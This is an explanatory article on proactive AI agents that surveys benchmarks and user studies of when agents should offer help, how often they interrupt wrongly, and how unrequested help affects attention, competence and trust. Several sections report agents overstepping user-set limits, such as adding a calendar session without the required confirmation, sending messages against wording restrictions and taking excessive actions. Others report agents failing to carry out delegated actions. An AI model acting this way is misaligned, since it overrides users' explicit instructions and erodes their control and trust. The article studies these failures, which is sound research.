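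Needs are harder to anticipate from screens than from chats because much of what appears on a screen doesn't indicate a need. *PIRA-Bench* (Chai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 recordings of phone and computer use, with about 32 screenshots each. In a typical recording, someone switches between chatting with a friend about a weekend meal and reading course notes. The agent should suggest booking the restaurant and summarising the notes. Chai and colleagues added idle scrolling and aimless app-switching to every recording, and some recordings contain nothing else. Three people marked the needs in each recording, and a need counted if at least two marked it.

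GPT-5.2 found 83.4% of the needs, but only 32.0% of its suggestions were right. People found 89.7% of the needs, and 98.8% of their suggestions were right, though they took 15 to 20 times as long as the models. This comparison favours people somewhat, because other people set the correct answers.

The gap was even wider on the recordings that contained no need. Chai and colleagues convert the average number of suggestions per recording, n, into a restraint score of 1 / (1 + ln(1 + n)), which equals 1 for an agent that makes none. GPT-5.2 scored 0.313, which corresponds to about eight unwanted suggestions per recording. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.496, which corresponds to fewer than two, so a more than fourfold difference in suggestions produces a much smaller difference in scores. The overall result is the restraint score multiplied by the F1 score. A silent agent gets zero because it finds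 no needs, while the result for an agent that always steps in depends on what it suggests. Overall, GPT-5.2 got 12.8 out of 100 and people got 90.4.

The 32% figure is for GPT-5.2 in the simplest set-up, in which it received ten screenshots at a time and gave its suggestions at the end. Chai and colleagues also built a framework that kept a list of unfinished tasks, deleted abandoned ones, and let the model label a screen as idle. With it, GPT-5.2's precision rose to 50.5% and its recall stayed at about 84%. In recordings where the user needed no help, its unwanted suggestions fell to between two and three per recording. Gemini 3.1 Pro also became more precise when users needed help, but it made slightly more suggestions when they didn't.

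When Chai and colleagues removed the irrelevant screens, GPT-5.2's precision rose to 92.2% with almost the same recall. The other three models gained 32 to 40 points. All four could recognise a need well enough when everything on the screen was relevant to one, but they had trouble ignoring irrelevant content, and real screens contain a lot of it.

### What do they need?

An agent that correctly detects a need still has to choose what kind of help to give. In ProAgentBench, models chose among 16 kinds, such as looking up information, writing code or translating. The best model, Qwen3-Max, chose correctly 38.2% of the time. But 35.1% of the requests in the full data set were for looking up information, so an agent that always guessed this would do nearly as well if the test had a similar mix of requests.

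Training on real behaviour helped more than any change to the instructions. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1-8B on 741 examples from their recordings. The model then chose the right kind of help 42.1% of the time, up from 32.3%, and its accuracy on when to help rose from 57.3% to 74.0%. Training on the same number of examples written by a language model raised these figures to only 34.8% and 62.1%. People asked for help in bursts separated by long gaps. A language model that decided whether to ask for help at the same candidate moments did not reproduce this pattern.

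Getting every detail right is harder still. In ProEvent, GPT-5.1 got 57.3% of events and 26.7% of whole timetables completely right, compared with 94.4% and 90.5% for people. When a user called Jerry wrote in a chat that he would no longer attend an activity, GPT-5.1 took him off the list of participants but left the activity in his own calendar. It also missed changes that people had expressed indirectly, such as "invite the same people". The standard is strict, since a single wrong time or place makes both the event and its timetable count as wrong, but a calendar saves little work if its owner has to check every entry.

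In all these tests the agent could choose to do nothing. *π-Bench* (May 2026) instead tests agents when the person has already asked for something. Language models play five users, including a marketer, a pharmacist and a law trainee, who each work with an agent over 20 sessions. A user opens a session with a vague request, such as preparing an update for a client, and leaves several requirements unstated, such as a file format that the two agreed on weeks earlier. The agent gets credit for each requirement that it meets unprompted or asks a specific question about. The user eventually has to spell out the rest.

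The proactivity score is the share of requirements for which the agent got credit. None of the nine models reached 70%. GPT-5.4 scored 67.0%, Claude Opus 4.6 65.5% and Qwen3.6 Plus 64.0%, and Kimi K2.5 came last with 43.1%. GPT-5.4 also played the users and decided when an agent deserved credit. Human experts disagreed with only 1.5% of those decisions, which reduces the concern that it had an unfair advantage.

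An agent that did only what it was told would score zero for proactivity but could still finish many of the tasks, because the user would eventually supply every missing requirement. Kimi K2.5 came close to this pattern and passed 61.6% of the checks on the finished work, more than several models with higher proactivity scores. On tasks that involved managing legal matters and handing them over to someone else, the models passed 84.1% of these checks on average but scored only 38.1% for proactivity. They usually drafted the document but didn't point out that papers were missing or that someone had to follow up.

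The models seldom asked questions. Depending on the model, their questions settled 8% to 12% of the requirements, while the user had to volunteer 26% to 47%. The proactivity score doesn't penalise unwanted additions or needless questions, so an agent that asked about everything could do very well. A score of 67% is therefore closer to recall than to precision.

Earlier sessions mattered a good deal. *π-Bench* contains 30 groups of related tasks. In one experiment, three models did the last task of each group with and without the earlier sessions.

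| Model | Proactivity with earlier sessions | Proactivity without them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5% | 64.9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 64.8% | 59.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.9% | 52.1% |

The average loss without a history was 9.5 points, but the quality of the finished work fell by only 2.5 points. Memory mainly saved users from repeating themselves, since the agent did the work almost as well once they had done so. GPT-5.4 still dealt with 65% of the requirements without any history, so it could get most of them from the files, from common sense or by asking.

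*ProactBench* tested 16 models on unstated needs in conversation, also in May 2026. In one example, a user has finished the paperwork for an event and signs off, mentioning that they will load the car after work the next day. To pass, the model has to do more than say a friendly goodbye, for example by suggesting that the user pack the car in reverse order so that the things they need first come out first. After a user had finished a task like this, the best model, GPT-5.5, made a useful suggestion 37.2% of the time, and 14 of the 16 models did so less than 20% of the time. Earlier in a conversation, the best models passed about three quarters of the tests.

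In a sample of eight models, 44% of the failures after a finished task were generic closing remarks, and another 45% repeated work the model had already delivered. People would probably have welcomed better replies. Human raters preferred replies that followed the benchmark's criteria over ordinary ones in 80% of 144 comparisons, ties excluded. However, the model that wrote the preferred replies had received the marking criteria for each case, and the raters compared answers side by side rather than receiving one themselves. GPT-5.5's lead also depended on the judge. On a smaller sample, GPT-5.5 led by 25.5 points with GPT-5.4 as the judge and by 5.0 points with Kimi K2.6.

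Models that interpret images also tend not to take the initiative. *ProactiveBench* (2026), which is unrelated to Lu and colleagues' benchmark of the same name, gave them questions they could answer only with someone's help, such as moving an object that blocked the view. They tended to give up or invent an answer instead of asking for help.

Both kinds of error may have the same cause. Developers train language models mainly to respond to the immediate prompt. A model told to find out whether a person needs help therefore offers some, and when someone makes a request, it does only what was asked. None of these studies tested this explanation, but it would account for agents that interrupt people who are idly scrolling and also overlook missing papers in a legal file.

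### Was the response acceptable?

An agent can guess a need correctly and still respond badly. HALO, the test by Pei and colleagues, is the most informative on this point because people judged every response and gave reasons for the ones they rejected. It simulates 50 people with email, a calendar, chats, contacts and a wallet, along with a database and some text files. If one of them has a trip in the calendar, the database may show that they lack some of the supplies they need, and a file may list who has to authorise purchases. Together these facts might justify reminding the person about the supplies but not ordering them.

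GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the 400 scenarios, and human reviewers checked them. Each scenario unfolds over four to six events and is about a missing prerequisite, a blocked activity, a risk or an optional opportunity. Each includes a point when help would be too early and a later point when it would be too late. At least one fact that matters for the decision is in the database or a file. The agent sees the events up to a certain point, can search without limit, and then takes at most one action.

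Pei and colleagues collected 800 responses from each of ten models, 8,000 in all, and 20 annotators judged them. The annotators rejected a response if the model stayed silent when it should have helped. When they rejected an intervention, they also recorded whether it came too early or too late, and whether it did too little or too much. The percentages below are shares of a model's 800 responses, and one response can be both too early and excessive.

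| Model | Acceptable | Stayed silent | Wrongly silent | Too early | Excessive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 72.9% | 30.1% | 7.4% | 10.5% | 7.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.8% | 31.8% | 6.8% | 10.9% | 8.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 65.3% | 3.6% | 0.9% | 21.4% | 14.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 56.6% | 2.6% | 0.1% | 24.3% | 16.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.8% | 3.9% | 0.1% | 27.6% | 19.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 55.1% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 25.4% | 19.8% |
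| GLM-5.3 Flash | 54.1% | 4.9% | 0.8% | 23.9% | 18.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 51.8% | 2.5% | 0.1% | 26.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 41.5% | 20.6% | 9.6% | 22.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 30.4% | 5.0% | 1.5% | 27.8% | 17.3% |

A permanently silent agent would probably score around 30%, about the same as GPT-OSS-20B. Pei and colleagues do not report this score, but their figures can be used to estimate it roughly. The annotators accepted Claude Opus 5.5's silence in 25% of its responses and found that it had spoken too early in another 11%. If silence was right in both groups, it was right about 36% of the time. Across all ten models, the same sum ranges from 24% to 36%. A silent agent might do slightly better than this estimate, because silence may also be right once it is too late to help. An agent that always stepped in could reach roughly 70%, but only if it made no other mistakes.

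By the same estimate, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 spoke at a little over 30% of the moments when silence seems to have been right, while the other eight models spoke at between 67% and 98% of them. The two best models therefore stand out mainly for holding back, although Grok 4.7 came third and almost never stayed silent.

The annotators rejected 3,575 responses, 2,188 of them for over-intervention, meaning that the help was too early, excessive or both. This is 61% of the rejections and 27% of all responses. Premature help was almost three times as common as late help, and excessive help was twice as common as insufficient help. Over-intervention made up more than half of the rejections in all four types of need and in all ten areas of life that the scenarios covered, such as family and finance. Across the ten models, its share ranged from 44% to 80% and was above half in six.

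This is the best evidence so far that current agents err towards doing too much. The exact percentage is less informative because it depends on the scenarios. Pei and colleagues built premature moments into each scenario and sampled early and late events about equally. A test with more late moments would have produced more cases of late help.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse than Gemini 3.8 Flash because it intervened too often. At each of 623 moments, the same annotator judged both models' responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened at 180 more of these moments than Gemini 3.8 Flash. It had 37 more accepted interventions but 129 fewer accepted silences, which left it with 92 fewer acceptable responses, a drop of 14.8 percentage points.

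Intervening less would not improve every agent. Pei and colleagues made the same comparison between Qwen3.5-9B and the larger, newer Qwen3.8-27B at 201 shared moments. The newer model also intervened much more often, by 27.4 points, but its acceptability was 14.4 points higher. The older model had often stayed silent when help was due, or offered too little. Together, the two comparisons suggest that more initiative helps an agent that misses needs but harms one that already catches them. However, the models in each pair also differ in other ways, so neither comparison isolates the effect of intervening more.

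One difference between the models is how much they looked up. Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 4.2 rounds of searches per response, and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.9. Across the ten models, those that searched more tended to have higher acceptability (correlation 0.885). Annotators accepted 59.0% of reminders when the agent had read something in the database or files, and 40.8% when it had not. They judged that 5.2% of reminders in the first group offered too little help, compared with 15.5% in the second.

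Part of this gap arises because better models search more and because some moments are easier. When Pei and colleagues compared responses at the same moment and adjusted for differences between models, the advantage of searching shrank from about 18 points to about 9. Some advantage is expected, because the test deliberately hides a decisive fact in the files. Still, a reminder about a trip is more useful if the agent has checked what the traveller lacks.

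Searching also helps an agent decide to say nothing. Gemini 3.8 Flash ran an average of 16.7 search commands before its accepted silences and 14.7 before its accepted interventions. Users may not realize that the agent searched more, on average, when it stayed silent. Extra reasoning seems to matter less, since Claude Opus 5.5 came within about three points of Gemini 3.8 Flash while generating less than a quarter as much reasoning text.

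The annotators rejected 991 interventions despite their good timing. Among these, 53% of the 623 reminders offered too little, while 76% of the 312 executed actions went too far. This contrast appeared in every model.

In one household scenario, a panel was stuck and the stored instructions warned against prying it open. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed on the warning and explained how to request a repairer. GPT-OSS-20B suggested freeing the panel and gave no usable contact. When agents took excessive actions, they often did something the person wanted but ignored a limit on how to do it. For example, one agent added details to a message even though the user had restricted its wording.

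A better response was usually possible. For 70% of the insufficient reminders, another model had produced an acceptable reminder at the same moment. For 75% of the excessive actions, another model had done something milder that the annotators accepted, such as a reminder or a draft. Agents should therefore usually find out more before reminding someone, and should usually consider a smaller step before acting.

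### Why 73% is not an everyday success rate

Scores from HALO, *π-Bench* and ProAgentBench can't be compared directly. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 72.9% in HALO, GPT-5.4 scored 67.0% in *π-Bench* and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 64.4% in ProAgentBench, but a silent agent would score about 30% in HALO, 0% in *π-Bench* and 50% in ProAgentBench. The benchmarks also measure different things. HALO counts acceptable responses, *π-Bench* counts unstated requirements, and ProAgentBench counts decisions about when to speak.

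DeepSeek-V3.2 took three of these tests. It made the right decision about timing 64.4% of the time in ProAgentBench, dealt with 53.3% of the unstated requirements in *π-Bench*, and got 47.0% of the events in ProEvent completely right. Its scores differ because the tests use different tasks and standards, so two models that took different tests cannot be ranked by their scores.

The scores also don't measure how often an agent would be wrong in everyday life. Every HALO scenario contains a developing need, but most moments of an ordinary day contain none, so even an agent with a good score can raise many false alarms. If Gemini 3.8 Flash spoke at 30% of the moments when no help was needed, in a day with 190 of them, it would raise 57 false alarms. The number would probably be lower, because HALO's quiet moments contain early signs of a real need, while most ordinary moments would give the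 agent nothing worth mentioning. But GPT-5.2 made eight suggestions per recording of idle scrolling, so a model may speak even when there is nothing worth mentioning.

The agents in HALO could message the user but, unlike most products, they also could not get an answer or permission before acting. Claude Duet has to show its user every message and payment first, which would stop many of the excessive actions before they did any harm. This requirement would not stop premature reminders, which were a larger share of the errors.

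Gemini 3.8 Flash leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 25 responses out of 800, a gap small enough that it could depend on the annotators' tastes. The annotators were also judging help for fictional people. A real user might tolerate several premature reminders if the agent once saved them from missing a flight, or might switch the agent off after two.

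## How do people react to help they did not ask for?

An unwanted message can break someone's concentration, make them feel that the agent doubts their ability, or make them trust it less. The main evidence on concentration comes from phone calls, emails and chat messages, and is older than language models. The evidence on the other two effects is newer, but it comes mostly from people who read about an agent rather than using one. A few studies have followed people who used a proactive assistant at work, and many of those people found it useful.

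### Lost attention

In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) asked 48 people, mostly German university students, to play a personnel manager and answer three batches of 12 emails. They worked through one batch undisturbed. During the other two, a "supervisor" phoned or messaged about every two minutes with a question they had to answer at once. The questions in one interrupted batch were about personnel matters, like the emails, and those in the other were about something unrelated, such as how many hot dogs to buy for a party of 240.

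| | No interruptions | Questions on the same topic | Questions on other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent on the emails | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Average number of errors | 1.94 | 1.93 | 1.84 |
| Stress (scale up to 20) | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration (scale up to 20) | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Effort (scale up to 20) | 9.5 | 11.0 | 11.5 |

The minutes exclude the time people spent answering the supervisor. People worked faster when someone kept interrupting them, and their emails were just as polite and accurate, if a little shorter. Mark and colleagues suggest that people hurry to make up for the time they expect to lose. But within about 20 minutes, the interruptions also led to more stress, frustration and effort. A company that tested its agent only for speed and errors would miss these effects.

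Questions on the same topic as the emails were no less disruptive than questions about hot dogs. This is evidence against the idea that an agent can interrupt freely as long as it sticks to what the person is working on. However, the supervisor's questions didn't help anyone write the emails, and Mark and colleagues cite earlier work in which interruptions that fitted the task very closely did help.

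The main evidence here on how long people in real offices take to recover from an interruption is Iqbal and Horvitz's *Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks* (2007). They logged the computer activity of 27 Microsoft employees for two weeks. If someone switched to their email or chat program within 15 seconds of an alert, Iqbal and Horvitz assumed that the alert was the reason. This happened after 41% of email alerts and 71% of chat alerts. People who switched after an email alert took an average of nine and a half minutes to return to any of the programs they had left, and then about sixteen more minutes to resume what they had been doing. For chat alerts, the averages were eight minutes and eleven minutes.

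Multiplying these times by the number of alerts an agent might send would overstate the time lost. The study recorded 5,747 email alerts and 4,487 chat alerts. At the average recovery time for each, the total would be about 3,900 hours, but the study recorded only 2,267 hours of computer use. The recovery periods must therefore overlap, and they include useful work on other things. People also took about as long to resume when they had waited several minutes before checking the message, so the delay may come from the difficulty of leaving an open inbox rather than from the alert itself.

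The direct delay from an interruption is much shorter. Medical Xpress' *Now where was I again?* (2009) describes a Cardiff University experiment in which people did a seven-step computer task. Even a five-second interruption slowed them at the next step, because they had to work out where they were and what they had planned to do. Some activities are easy to pick up again. In *Souffleur* (2026), after a break of about a minute in a spoken conversation with an AI, people took a median of about three seconds to resume it, although seven participants ended the conversation instead.

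None of these interruptions was an AI suggestion. An agent's messages should be less disruptive because a user can ignore them without offending anybody, whereas a supervisor expects an answer and a colleague on chat may be waiting for one. But judging a suggestion takes longer than saying how many people are in the department, and the user may also have to check what the agent has already done. The short delay while people find their place probably applies to AI suggestions too, but the sixteen minutes may not, unless the suggestion also leads people into their inbox.

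Timing also affects how people react. *Counting the Wait* (2026), an experiment on waiting times, summarises earlier research in which interruptions between two parts of a task were reliably less disruptive than interruptions during a part. An agent that responds to every action does not wait for these breaks. In *Oops, Not Now* (2026), ten people played a game with an AI helper called PEARL, and four of them complained that it interrupted them by commenting while they were still placing a piece or before they had finished a set of changes. Few objected to what it said, and several of the same people liked its explanations when they asked for them.

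People may still prefer interruptions to silence. For *Notifications and Awareness* (2010), Iqbal and Horvitz recorded 20 Microsoft employees for a week with email alerts and a week without. Turning the alerts off did not significantly reduce how often people switched between programs or increase the share of time they spent on their main work. Twelve people opened their email 41% less often on average, while the other eight opened it far more often, apparently to check what they were missing. Some of this split is probably chance, since anyone's email use varies from week to week.

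In the final survey, 17 of the 18 people who answered wanted their email alerts back. One said of having alerts, "I know I am more productive when I don't", but liked keeping up with new mail. Most alerts had disrupted them little. The 16 people who reacted to any alerts within a minute did so for only about a quarter of them, and the sender and subject were often enough to tell whether a message could wait. An agent's notifications could be as easy to ignore if they were as short. But an agent may notify people about a need they don't have, whereas every email alert was for a message that had arrived.

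### Feeling less competent

When a colleague offers someone help they haven't asked for, the offer may imply that they can't manage alone. Harari and Amir (2025), in *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, tested whether an AI system's offer has the same effect. They call it *self-threat*, a challenge to someone's view of themselves as good or successful. At work, that view depends largely on being competent and independent. Asking for help should be less threatening because the person chooses when and how to get it and, between colleagues, because asking is part of a normal exchange of favours.

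Harari and Amir asked full-time workers in the United States to imagine preparing a presentation for a client. In the first experiment, 761 people each read one of four versions. The helper was either ChatGPT or a colleague called Taylor, and either the participant asked for help or the helper offered it. The second experiment had 571 participants and a fictional PowerPoint assistant called PPointAI, which either responded to a request, offered to work on some ideas and asked whether to proceed, or delivered a draft presentation without being asked. Harari and Amir registered their plan for this experiment in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

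Participants then rated statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Five statements measured self-threat, for example that the helper "makes me question my competence". Four measured participants' willingness to accept the help.

| Helper | How the help began | Self-threat | Willingness to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleague | On request | 1.83 | 6.24 |
| Colleague | Unrequested offer | 2.83 | 5.46 |
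| ChatGPT | On request | 2.37 | 5.43 |
| ChatGPT | Unrequested offer | 2.70 | 4.91 |
| PPointAI | On request | 2.47 | 5.38 |
| PPointAI | Unrequested offer | 2.93 | 4.88 |
| PPointAI | Unrequested draft | 2.84 | 5.08 |

Unrequested help was more threatening in both experiments, but the effect was much larger for the colleague than for ChatGPT. Harari and Amir measured the effect with partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in people's answers that the type of help explains. In the first experiment, this was 6.9% for the colleague and 0.8% for ChatGPT. In the second, it was 2.2% for the three types of help together. For ChatGPT, the gap of 0.33 points is about a quarter of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much answers vary.

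The average reactions were also mild. On a scale where 4 is neutral, the typical participant disagreed that the AI threatened them, even when it interrupted, and was still fairly willing to accept its help. The experiments therefore show a small average shift rather than widespread offence, although some people may have reacted much more strongly.

Self-threat probably explains only part of the lower willingness to accept help. In the second experiment, each extra point of self-threat was associated with 0.47 points less willingness. PPointAI's unrequested offer raised self-threat by 0.46 points, which would lower willingness by about 0.22. The actual drop was 0.50, so more than half of it must have other causes. Harari and Amir mention that the loss of control and autonomy may contribute. The story participants read may be another cause, since those told they had asked for help had a reason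 to think they wanted it. Self-threat and willingness were also measured in the same questionnaire, so someone who disliked the assistant could have rated it badly on both.

Harari and Amir thought an offer might be less threatening than a finished draft because it leaves the decision to the user. They found no significant difference, and the offer scored slightly higher for threat. If this result holds outside the experiment, asking "Would you like me to proceed?" still suggests to people that they need help. Asking first has other advantages, such as preventing mistakes, but the experiment could not really test that with a draft presentation in an imagined office.

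In the first experiment, people also found it more threatening to ask ChatGPT for help than to ask the colleague (2.37 points versus 1.83). An agent that waits to be asked therefore doesn't remove the threat entirely. Harari and Amir also cite a 2024 study by Diebel and colleagues, in which proactive AI support could lower people's sense of competence, particularly when the AI displayed a lot of knowledge. A more capable agent could therefore make this problem worse.

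Other people will judge a presentation, so doubts about competence are likely to matter, whereas an agent that notices a cheaper television casts no doubt on anyone's ability. The participants also had not chosen or set up their helper, unlike the writers in *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026), who could customise theirs. Harari and Amir acknowledge that they measured what people said they would do after reading a few sentences, which may differ from how people treat an assistant they use every day.

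### Lost trust

Trust depends on what an agent has done before, so it takes more than a few sentences to study. Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, therefore built Proactivity-Gym, a simulation that follows an agent and its user for seven to ten simulated days. It contains 124 tasks across ten stories from areas such as shopping, travel and research. A language model plays the user, but fixed rules determine what the user approves, so the agent cannot talk the model into giving permission.

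In one story, a user called Jordan asks whether a monitor really costs £150. A good agent would answer, work out that Jordan's laptop needs a £10 cable to connect to it, and plan a stock check for the next day. If Jordan buys both, the agent can help again when photos of the delivery show the wrong cable, and when the monitor's price later drops while the shop will still refund the difference.

Every story has three versions of the user, each allowing the agent a different level of action. One version of Jordan wants the agent to ask before even saving a shopping plan. The second lets it save the plan but not buy anything, and the third also lets it spend the £160. An agent can therefore do the same work perfectly for all three and still go too far for one or not far enough for another.

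Oh and colleagues tested nine models with different harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and memory. They turned off extended reasoning for the main test. Claude Opus 5 did best, averaging 65.1 out of 100 for task capability, which covers finding needs and doing the work correctly. It scored 51.7% for timing and chose the action level the user wanted in 52.4% of tasks.

The timing score measures whether the agent deals with the more urgent of two competing tasks and explicitly postpones the other, not how often it interrupts at a bad moment. Each story contains one such choice, for example between reviewing Jordan's purchase before orders close and discussing a warranty that can wait until Sunday. Claude Opus 5 chose the urgent task about 79% of the time but postponed the other only about 54% of the time. All the other models scored below 20% for timing, mostly because they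 rarely postponed anything explicitly.

In Proactivity-Gym, agents sometimes did too much and sometimes too little. When the user had delegated an action, Claude Opus 5 made no valid attempt to carry it out in 46% of cases, and the average across all the models was 77%. In HALO, by contrast, Pei and colleagues found that agents mostly did too much, but those agents could not ask for permission. Agents in Proactivity-Gym could, so some may have asked or made suggestions when they already had permission to act.

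To find out how people react to such mismatches, Oh and colleagues showed written records of an agent at work to 30 people, mostly students and all familiar with language models. In one record, a user taking a language class tells the agent to always get confirmation before adding a review session to the calendar. On day 2, the agent asks first. On day 4, it adds a 15-minute session without asking and afterwards tells the user. The session fits the user's calendar and nothing goes wrong. Participants imagined being the user and rated their trust from 1 to 5 after days 2, 4 and 7.

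Trust fell by an average of 1.86 points when the agent went from respecting the user's wishes to ignoring them, but rose by only 1.27 when it went back to respecting them. In records where the agent behaved well, then badly, then well again, trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, although participants rated the appropriateness of the last action 4.71 out of 5. They evidently approved of that action but trusted the agent less to do the same next time.

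The 1.86-point fall covers both agents that acted without permission and agents that kept asking after the user had told them to go ahead. One participant wrote, "I stopped trusting it after it asked the user again twice". But another test suggests that people forgive too much asking more easily than acting without permission. Participants chose between an agent whose work was complete but at the wrong action level and one whose work was incomplete but at the right level. When the user wanted to approve everything first, participants chose the incomplete work 68.3% of the time. When the user had delegated the task, they chose it only 15.0% of the time, so they usually preferred an agent that asked unnecessarily to one that left something out.

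This helps to explain why asking first made no difference to Harari and Amir's participants. Nobody in the stories had told PPointAI what it was allowed to do, so the finished draft broke no agreement. In the calendar example, the user had given an instruction and repeated it the day before the agent ignored it. When people have told an agent to ask before acting, a confirmation request may protect their trust even if it does little for their pride.

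Oh and colleagues also asked when people would want an agent to do its work. People accepted correct help that competed with the user's current task in only 26.7% of answers, but they accepted help prepared overnight in 97.8%, even if it needed correcting in the morning. Interruptions explain only part of this difference. In one scenario, the user was finishing a job application before a deadline and needed 8 points of a limited AI allowance. The immediate help would have left only 4, so people had good reason to refuse it.

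A fairer comparison removed the conflict, so the user only had to spend ten minutes reviewing the immediate help. Participants still preferred the overnight version 64.4% of the time. People do seem to like finding finished work in the morning, but the margin was much smaller than before. One participant who preferred immediate help explained that they could then correct the agent if it went in the wrong direction.

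Participants rated written scenarios, so their ratings could exaggerate or understate the reaction to a real agent. The records stated the user's instruction clearly and reported that the agent had ignored it, and the questionnaire then asked whether asking or acting had been appropriate. A busy person might not notice that the agent hadn't asked about a 15-minute calendar entry. But nobody in the study lost money or had to apologise, and trust might fall further after a mistake with consequences. Three ratings over an imagined week also can't show how long trust takes to recover.

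Language models that judged the simulated runs missed most of this. Oh and colleagues had two models, Qwen 3.8-27B and Gemini 3.8 Flash, rate how much a user would trust each agent. The table shows the average ratings across harnesses for five of the nine models.

| Model | Task capability (0–100) | Right action level | Trust according to LLM judges (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.1 | 52.4% | 4.25 |
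| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55.0 | 50.5% | 3.87 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.7 | 51.4% | 3.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 43.9 | 47.0% | 3.51 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 20.5 | 42.1% | 1.85 |

The judges' trust more than doubled from the weakest model to the strongest, but the share of tasks on which the agent chose the right level of action rose by only about ten percentage points. Across all the runs, the judges' ratings correlated at 0.70 with task capability but only 0.23 with choosing the right level. The judges seem to have treated good work as a reason for trust even when the agent had ignored the user's wishes. The rating form may have encouraged this, because it covered qualities such as technical competence, understandability and reliability, and a capable agent can score well on most of these while doing more than the user wanted.

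The two judges also agreed closely on which agents deserved trust, so adding a second judge did not reveal the problem. The comparison with people is indirect, though, because participants rated scripted records in which only the action level changed, while the judges rated simulated runs that differed in many ways. For a direct comparison, researchers would have to give the judges the same records.

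When Oh and colleagues let GPT-5.6 Sol reason for longer, its task capability score rose from 50.0 to 58.9, but it still chose the right action level only a little over half the time. A developer who relied on LLM judges might therefore release a more capable agent and expect users to trust it more, even though it was no better at respecting their wishes.

### What people do with real assistants

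Programmers have worked with unrequested suggestions for years, because many code editors propose the next few lines as they type. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) cites a study in which developers rejected about 70% of the suggestions from GitHub Copilot. Programmers can tolerate a 30% acceptance rate, which would seem terrible for a proactive agent, because they can reject a suggestion with almost no effort by typing on. The rate is therefore weak evidence of how people would react to an agent that sends messages to their phones.

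*Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied a tool that interrupts more noticeably. The researchers added a proactive feature to the AI assistant in Fleet, a code editor made by JetBrains, where two of them work. Professional developers used it on their own projects for five working days in May and June 2025. The feature displayed a small notice that developers could open, dismiss or ignore. Opening it started a chat with suggestions for improving the code.

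The notice appeared most often after a developer made a commit, which saves a finished piece of work to the project's history. It also appeared when a developer had given the AI an unclear instruction or had just turned down a change it proposed.

| When the notice appeared | Number of notices | Opened |
|---|---|---|
| After a commit | 155 | 52% |
| After an unclear instruction | 35 | 46% |
| After the developer turned down an AI change | 39 | 31% |

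Developers dismissed 62% of the notices that appeared after they had rejected a change, and one developer compared them to advertising. They were much more receptive after a commit, when they had finished something and were ready to check it. This fits the older research on interruptions between tasks. But timing may not be the whole explanation, because the notices after a commit offered to review finished work, while the others offered another attempt at the rejected change.

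A developer can open a notice without accepting the help. Kuo and colleagues timed how long developers took to accept or copy suggested code, and recorded 33 such times in chats that the proactive feature started. If each came from a different notice, about one notice in seven led to code that the developer used. This estimate is rough, and a review can be useful even if the developer doesn't copy anything. For example, one developer learned from a suggestion that loading a file might cause an error.

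Developers took an average of 45 seconds to act on these proactive suggestions and 101 seconds to act on ones they had requested. Kuo and colleagues see this as a sign that well-timed help is easier to understand. But part of the gap is probably because the proactive suggestions were mostly ready-made changes that developers could apply directly, while 42% of the requested ones were example code that they had to adapt.

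The developers had mixed opinions of the suggestions. In the final survey of 15 developers, 66% said the suggestions helped them finish tasks faster, but only 27% considered them reliable and 47% felt comfortable accepting them. The number of computers using the feature fell from 18 on the first day to 8 on the fifth. The share of notices opened stayed stable over the week, but this could be because the less interested developers had dropped out. Eight of the 18 participants chose to keep using the feature after the study, which is a fairly good result for a prototype whose suggestions most of them didn't consider reliable.

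Unrequested help has benefited other people more clearly. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) describes a study of 89 patients who filled in medical history forms. Some received explanations of medical terms automatically, while others had to press a help button. With the automatic explanations, patients finished 18% faster and reported their symptoms more accurately. The explanations were about the question they were already trying to answer, and many people who misunderstand a medical term don't realise they should press a button.

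In *Pro²Assist* (2026), 20 people tried an assistant in smart glasses that guides its wearer through practical tasks, and 90% found it useful. Agreement was particularly strong among people new to the task, while several of those who had done it before wanted shorter messages. The ProAgent study also reported favourable ratings, but in both studies the researchers were evaluating their own system.

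## What happens when an agent acts on a wrong guess?

A developer who disliked a notice in the code editor Fleet could close it, and a wrong guess did no further harm. When an agent acts on its own, nobody checks its guess first. Suppose an agent drafts 100 replies to a user's messages and misunderstands the situation in ten of them. If the user reads every draft and catches eight of the ten mistakes, two bad replies go out. If the agent sends the replies itself, all ten go out, and the user may first hear about a mistake from the recipient.

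Reading drafts doesn't catch every error, because people approve things that look right at a glance. In *4 major reasons you won’t catch me using Meta’s Muse*, Grush (2026) imagines an employee who approves an agent's plan for a business report and learns only after the report has gone to management that the agent misread a source. Still, a user who sees the plan has some chance of stopping it.

Some executed actions are much harder to reverse than others, and Pei and colleagues acknowledge that HALO's action levels don't capture this difference. Even a quick reversal may come too late for other people. If an agent wrongly cancels a dinner and the user restores it ten minutes later, a guest may already have made other plans. That guest never chose to use the agent and had no chance to correct it.

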